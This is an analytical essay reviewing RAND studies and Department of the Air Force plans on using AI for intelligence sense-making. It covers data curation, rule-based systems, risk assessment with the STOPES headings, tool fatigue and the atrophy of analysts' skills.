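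The study's survey of AI is also out of date. Menthe and colleagues published it nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover today's language models or the agents built on them, which can carry out tasks with many steps. In 2021 the obvious routine work to automate was finding objects in images. A language model can also search thousands of reports for answers to a question asked in ordinary English, summarise what it finds and draft an assessment. That makes it easier to deal with hard-to-search databases, and software could now do some of what counted as analysis in 2021. The Air Force would still have to connect its databases to such a model and decide which collections its analysts may leave unexamined.

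## The 2025 study of AI for combining intelligence, and its demands on the workforce

PAF's 2021 study proposed giving routine work to software and leaving judgement to analysts. Its March 2025 study, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, examines a task that involves a good deal of both. Sense-making means combining information from several kinds of intelligence into an understanding that a commander can act on. For example, if a drone films a truck while a signals analyst picks up a radio transmission from the same road, someone has to work out whether the transmission came from the truck and what the truck is doing there.

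Warren and colleagues set out to identify the data, technology, processes and policies that the DAF would need for this work over the next decade. They focused on finding, fixing and tracking targets, which means detecting them, locating them and following them as they move.

Analysts often use the term more broadly. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, uses it to include forming hypotheses, judging between rival interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. For example, a team could track a missile launcher perfectly and still disagree about why it left its base.

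### Mapping the work

The researchers first mapped where the DAF does its sense-making, who does it, and what tools and data they use. They then identified the most significant challenges, assessed how AI could address them and proposed AI options. Warren and colleagues say any organisation that does sense-making could use the same approach. Their advice for AF DCGS also applies to the Space Force's counterparts of the ISR wings and to air operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns.

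A simple invented example shows why it helps to draw the map before choosing software.

| Step | Where | With what | By whom | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a possible launcher in a satellite image | Analysis site A | Imagery software | Imagery analyst | 10 |
| Pick out a radio signal from the same district | Analysis site B | Signals database | Signals analyst | 10 |
| Decide whether the image and the signal concern the same launcher | Analysis site A | Both databases, chat | Analyst who combines sources | 60 |
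| Pass the position to the people choosing targets | Air operations centre | Targeting software | Targeting staff | 5 |

The steps take 85 minutes if done in sequence. A detector that halves the image search time saves five minutes, while a program that halves the report matching time saves thirty. The Air Force could easily buy the detector anyway, because object detection is a familiar product and the matching is less visible, taking place in chat rooms and between databases.

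Warren and colleagues emphasise several difficulties that a better algorithm would not solve. Data may lack the labels that software needs, analysts may already have too many tools, and their skills may fade once software does their work.

### Filing intelligence by object

Intelligence organisations have traditionally filed reports by the sensor or office that produced them. In object-based production, they file information by the person, place or thing it concerns. A launcher, for example, gets a single record that holds every image, intercepted signal and written report about it. An analyst can then open that record instead of searching several databases.

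Warren and colleagues advise the DAF to build its datasets carefully and attach the right metadata, such as when and where a sensor collected an image. They consider this necessary for object-based production and for developing algorithms later.

Small gaps in metadata can cause large errors. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher at 09:00, but the report gives only the time of filing, 12:00. At 12:00 an antenna picks up a launcher's radio 80 kilometres from the photographed position. Software that uses the filing time will count two launchers, since one can't be in both places at once. With the collection time, it could calculate that a single launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would have covered the distance in two hours. There might still be two launchers, but the software could allow for there being only one.

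Metadata also has to show where a report came from. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a launcher is at a certain site, or odds of 1 to 4. They then receive a report that is four times as likely to appear if the launcher is there as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 80%. But if the second report merely repeats the first, the chance is still 50%. Without metadata showing that both reports have the same origin, software will count them as independent and overstate the case for a strike by putting the chance at 80%.

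This curation requires people who know what the data means, and they are often the analysts whose time the software is supposed to save. They have to do the work before anyone sees the benefit, which may go to a different office.

### Why old-fashioned AI still has a use

Warren and colleagues find that rule-based expert systems remain relevant. They extend their advice on curating data to "knowledge representations", the facts and rules these systems use.

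For example, an expert system might use a rule to report a possible air-defence battery if a search radar and at least three launchers are within two kilometres of each other. Writing the rule doesn't require thousands of pictures of batteries, which helps when an adversary has only a few batteries. Analysts can also read the rule to see how it will fail, such as by missing a battery if the enemy starts parking its launchers three kilometres apart.

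The rule still needs something to find the vehicles, and a machine-learning detector could do that. But the combination is less reliable than either part appears on its own. Suppose the battery has one radar and three launchers, and the detector finds each vehicle 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will find all four only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the rule will miss about a third of the batteries even though the rule itself is correct. Requiring two launchers instead of three would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms.

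Language models have somewhat weakened the case for expert systems, since they can also work from written knowledge without someone turning it all into formal rules. But a short list of rules is still much easier to inspect than a language model, and it gives the same answer every time.

### Starting with tools that fit the existing work

The study's scheme for comparing ways of adopting AI separates nondisruptive from disruptive adoption. Nondisruptive AI fits into the way people already work. In the launcher example, it might suggest earlier reports on the same launcher within the database the analyst already uses. Disruptive AI changes the work. A program might maintain the records of all launchers on its own, with an analyst involved only when reports conflict. The Air Force would then have to decide who is responsible for the records, what work the analysts do and how to train them for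 it.

Warren and colleagues expect the DAF to need disruptive AI later and advise it to prepare by adopting nondisruptive AI early. CSET's 2025 brief on the Air Force similarly recommends automating "onerous, low-complexity tasks" throughout the service.

One objection is that tools that fit the existing process may help preserve a process that needs replacing. The Air Force's history supports this. When the service still judged analysts by the number of products they turned out, a tool that fit their workflow perfectly would have helped them write more reports that nobody used. To fix that, the service had to change how it assigned crews to aircraft. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of the Air Force (2026) comes closer to this view, calling for "deliberate redesign of operational workflows, organizational structures, and policies".

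The researchers answer that small changes should come first because they prepare the organisation for large ones. This is plausible. Analysts who use a matching program for a year while still checking its matches will learn where it goes wrong, and the Air Force will have had to clean up its data to make the program work. Both would be useful for a more disruptive system. But the approach depends on the Air Force going on to make the large changes, and it has less reason to do so once its old process is more comfortable. It would help to set a condition for the next step in advance, such as a level of accuracy at which analysts stop checking routine matches.

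The time for preparation may also be shorter than it looked in March 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, some AI-generated intelligence products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. The Air Force is also planning for AI agents, and Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them.

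### Six kinds of risk

Warren and colleagues advise every DAF organisation that does sense-making to assess the risks of any AI tool it proposes, at the time it proposes it. To show how, they assessed the risks of a hypothetical AI system using social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability analysis.

The same six headings appear, under the name STOPES, in a Defense Department risk guide on the Tradewind AI website. The guide adds operational and sustainability headings to PEST, a common checklist of political, economic, social and technological factors. Its questions are meant to make people think about risk, not to serve as a pass-or-fail test or a permit to operate a system.

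The table applies the headings to an invented program that decides which reports concern the same launcher.

| Heading | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Social | Will analysts accept its matches without looking, or ignore it altogether? |
| Technological | What does it do with reports that lack a time or position, or that an enemy has planted? |
| Operational | Can a site keep working if a war cuts its connection to the program? |
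| Political | Will allies let the Air Force feed their reports into it? |
| Economic | Who pays to update it when the first contract ends? |
| Sustainability | How much electricity does it use, and can the Air Force supply that for years? |

A laboratory test would answer only part of the technological question. The other questions depend on people, contracts and alliances, and problems with any of these can make a program fail even if its technology works. The answers also affect one another. For example, if nobody pays for updates, the program's matches get worse, but analysts who learned to trust it in its first year may continue to do so.

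Analyzing a notional system can reveal what questions to ask, but the Air Force would have to collect evidence from real systems to learn how likely any of these failures is.

The department's 2026 strategy deals with some of these risks. For example, it gives priority to suppliers who allow use for "any lawful purpose", which reduces the risk that a company will forbid a use the Air Force wants. In other respects it departs from the study's advice. The department's Data and AI Board is to shift from risk management to "aggressive barrier removal", and testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision to field a system rather than complete an exhaustive checklist. The strategy then calls for continuous testing, with standards that depend on the risk to the mission. That could work well for a program that drafts award citations, but one that locates launchers for a targeting team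 may make a serious error before continuous testing finds the fault.

### What the software asks of analysts

Warren and colleagues want analysts to anticipate how an AI system will fail by learning the limits of its training data or its rules. This can help analysts find many more errors. Suppose a detector trained on desert images makes 1,000 identifications, 900 in desert and 100 in snow. It gets 5% of the desert identifications wrong (45 errors) and 40% of the snow identifications wrong (40 errors). An analyst with time to check 100 identifications at random would expect to find eight or nine errors. If she knows about the training data, she can check the 100 from the snow and find 40.

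She can do this only if somebody tells her what data the developers used to train the detector. A supplier may regard that as a trade secret, and a large language model's training data is too vast for anyone to know in detail. In such cases, the Air Force would have to find the weak spots by testing and tell analysts the results.

The study also discusses "tool fatigue", the weariness that comes from repeatedly having to learn new software. If a tool saves an analyst 15 minutes a day but takes 20 hours to learn, she needs 80 working days to recover the time she spent learning it. If the Air Force replaces it after 60, she has lost time overall and will probably be less willing to learn the next one. Warren and colleagues recommend that ISR wings and air operations centres be selective, favour tools that fit existing workflows and insist that new tools reduce the need for training support.

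This recommendation is in tension with the one about anticipating errors, because an analyst can start using a well-designed tool in ten minutes without learning that it fails in snow. The Air Force could do both by buying tools that take little training to operate and using the time saved to teach analysts how the tools fail.

Skill atrophy is the loss of skills that people no longer practise. An analyst who sees only the frames a detector has flagged gets no practice at finding a camouflaged launcher in an unmarked image, a skill she needs to notice when the detector has missed one. New analysts may never learn this skill. Warren and colleagues recommend that the department's chief data and AI officer develop a plan to limit the problem. The plan could include datasets to train analysts and help them recognise useful data "in the wild".

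The Air Force could also use such datasets to measure the loss, by testing analysts twice a year, without software, on images with known answers and tracking whether their scores fell. It wouldn't need to preserve every skill. If software counts trucks more accurately than people do and a second program can check the count, little is lost when analysts forget how to count them quickly. The skills worth keeping are the ones analysts need to catch the software's mistakes or to work without it if an enemy cut the connection.

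### Later studies and plans

After the Air Force announced a reorganisation in February 2024, Frank Kendall, then its secretary, commissioned RAND to look for gaps in airmen's skills. RAND's *Identification of Potential U.S. Air Force Skill Gaps* (2025) compares the skills of active-duty personnel with those that a conflict with a peer competitor would require. Obis reports in *Air Force lacks critical skills in digital fluency, data analysis* that the gaps include intelligence analysis, digital fluency, multi-domain operations, strategic decision-making and collaboration with allies.

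This supports PAF's 2016 finding that analysts often lacked the knowledge for wars other than counterinsurgency. It makes skill atrophy more worrying, since the Air Force would be losing skills it was already short of. But it is not evidence of atrophy, because a new kind of war can require knowledge analysts don't have, whether or not they use software.

The Air Force may also have trouble noticing the loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen Confused and Understaffed for Elements of ACE, Report Says* quotes a RAND report of 16 April 2025, probably the same study, in which experts said that the service's job codes did not accurately reflect airmen's skills and that its personnel databases did not track those skills comprehensively. An analyst's file might show six years as an imagery analyst, but not whether she can still read a radar image unaided.

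The department's plans since then have concentrated on teaching people to use AI. In its April 2026 strategy, it promises basic AI literacy for everyone and more advanced training for some, so that staff can "understand, use, monitor, and evaluate" AI. Monitoring and evaluation come close to what Warren and colleagues wanted analysts to learn. The department also plans to consolidate duplicate systems, which might relieve some tool fatigue. The strategy lists better sense-making and intelligence analysis among the uses of AI, but it has no training plan for intelligence analysts and doesn't address skill loss. The closest it comes is a promise of "robust fallback mechanisms" if AI systems fail, which, if the fallback is a person, will work only as long as that person can still do the job.

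A hiring and talent plan followed the same month. According to the Department of the Air Force's announcement, *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*, AI specialists could advance as technical experts without becoming managers, and people in or seeking AI roles would have to prove their skills instead of just completing courses. Intelligence analysts could benefit from both ideas, since PAF had found in 2016 that military careers made it hard to build expertise in one subject, but the career track is for AI professionals. The plan came from the chief data and AI office. Warren and colleagues had wanted the head of that office to take charge of preventing skill atrophy, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

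In May 2026 David Wolfe, the Air Force's most senior enlisted member, said the service was preparing to train every airman in AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reports that the start date was still unclear. His examples of using AI were paperwork for promotions and awards, where a person would still make the decision. This general training could help an analyst write better requests to a language model, but it is unlikely to teach her which launchers a particular detector misses.

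RAND returned to training in August 2026 with a paper arguing that the department should treat fluency in technology as part of readiness for war. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, the authors propose "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that officers and warrant officers would accumulate over their careers. They recommend a small trial first, because few studies have assessed such certificates in military or government organisations. The scheme might later include enlisted personnel, who make up many of the analysts in AF DCGS. The article mentions no provision for intelligence analysts or for preventing skill loss, though the authors want training tailored to particular career fields.

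PAF has separately studied how intelligence careers should change if people move between bases less often, according to RAND's *All Publications* page for the division. Longer postings could give analysts more time to master a subject, but whether they stayed in practice would depend on the work they did. If software did all the searching, an analyst could spend five years on one country's missile forces and still be unable to find a launcher without the software.
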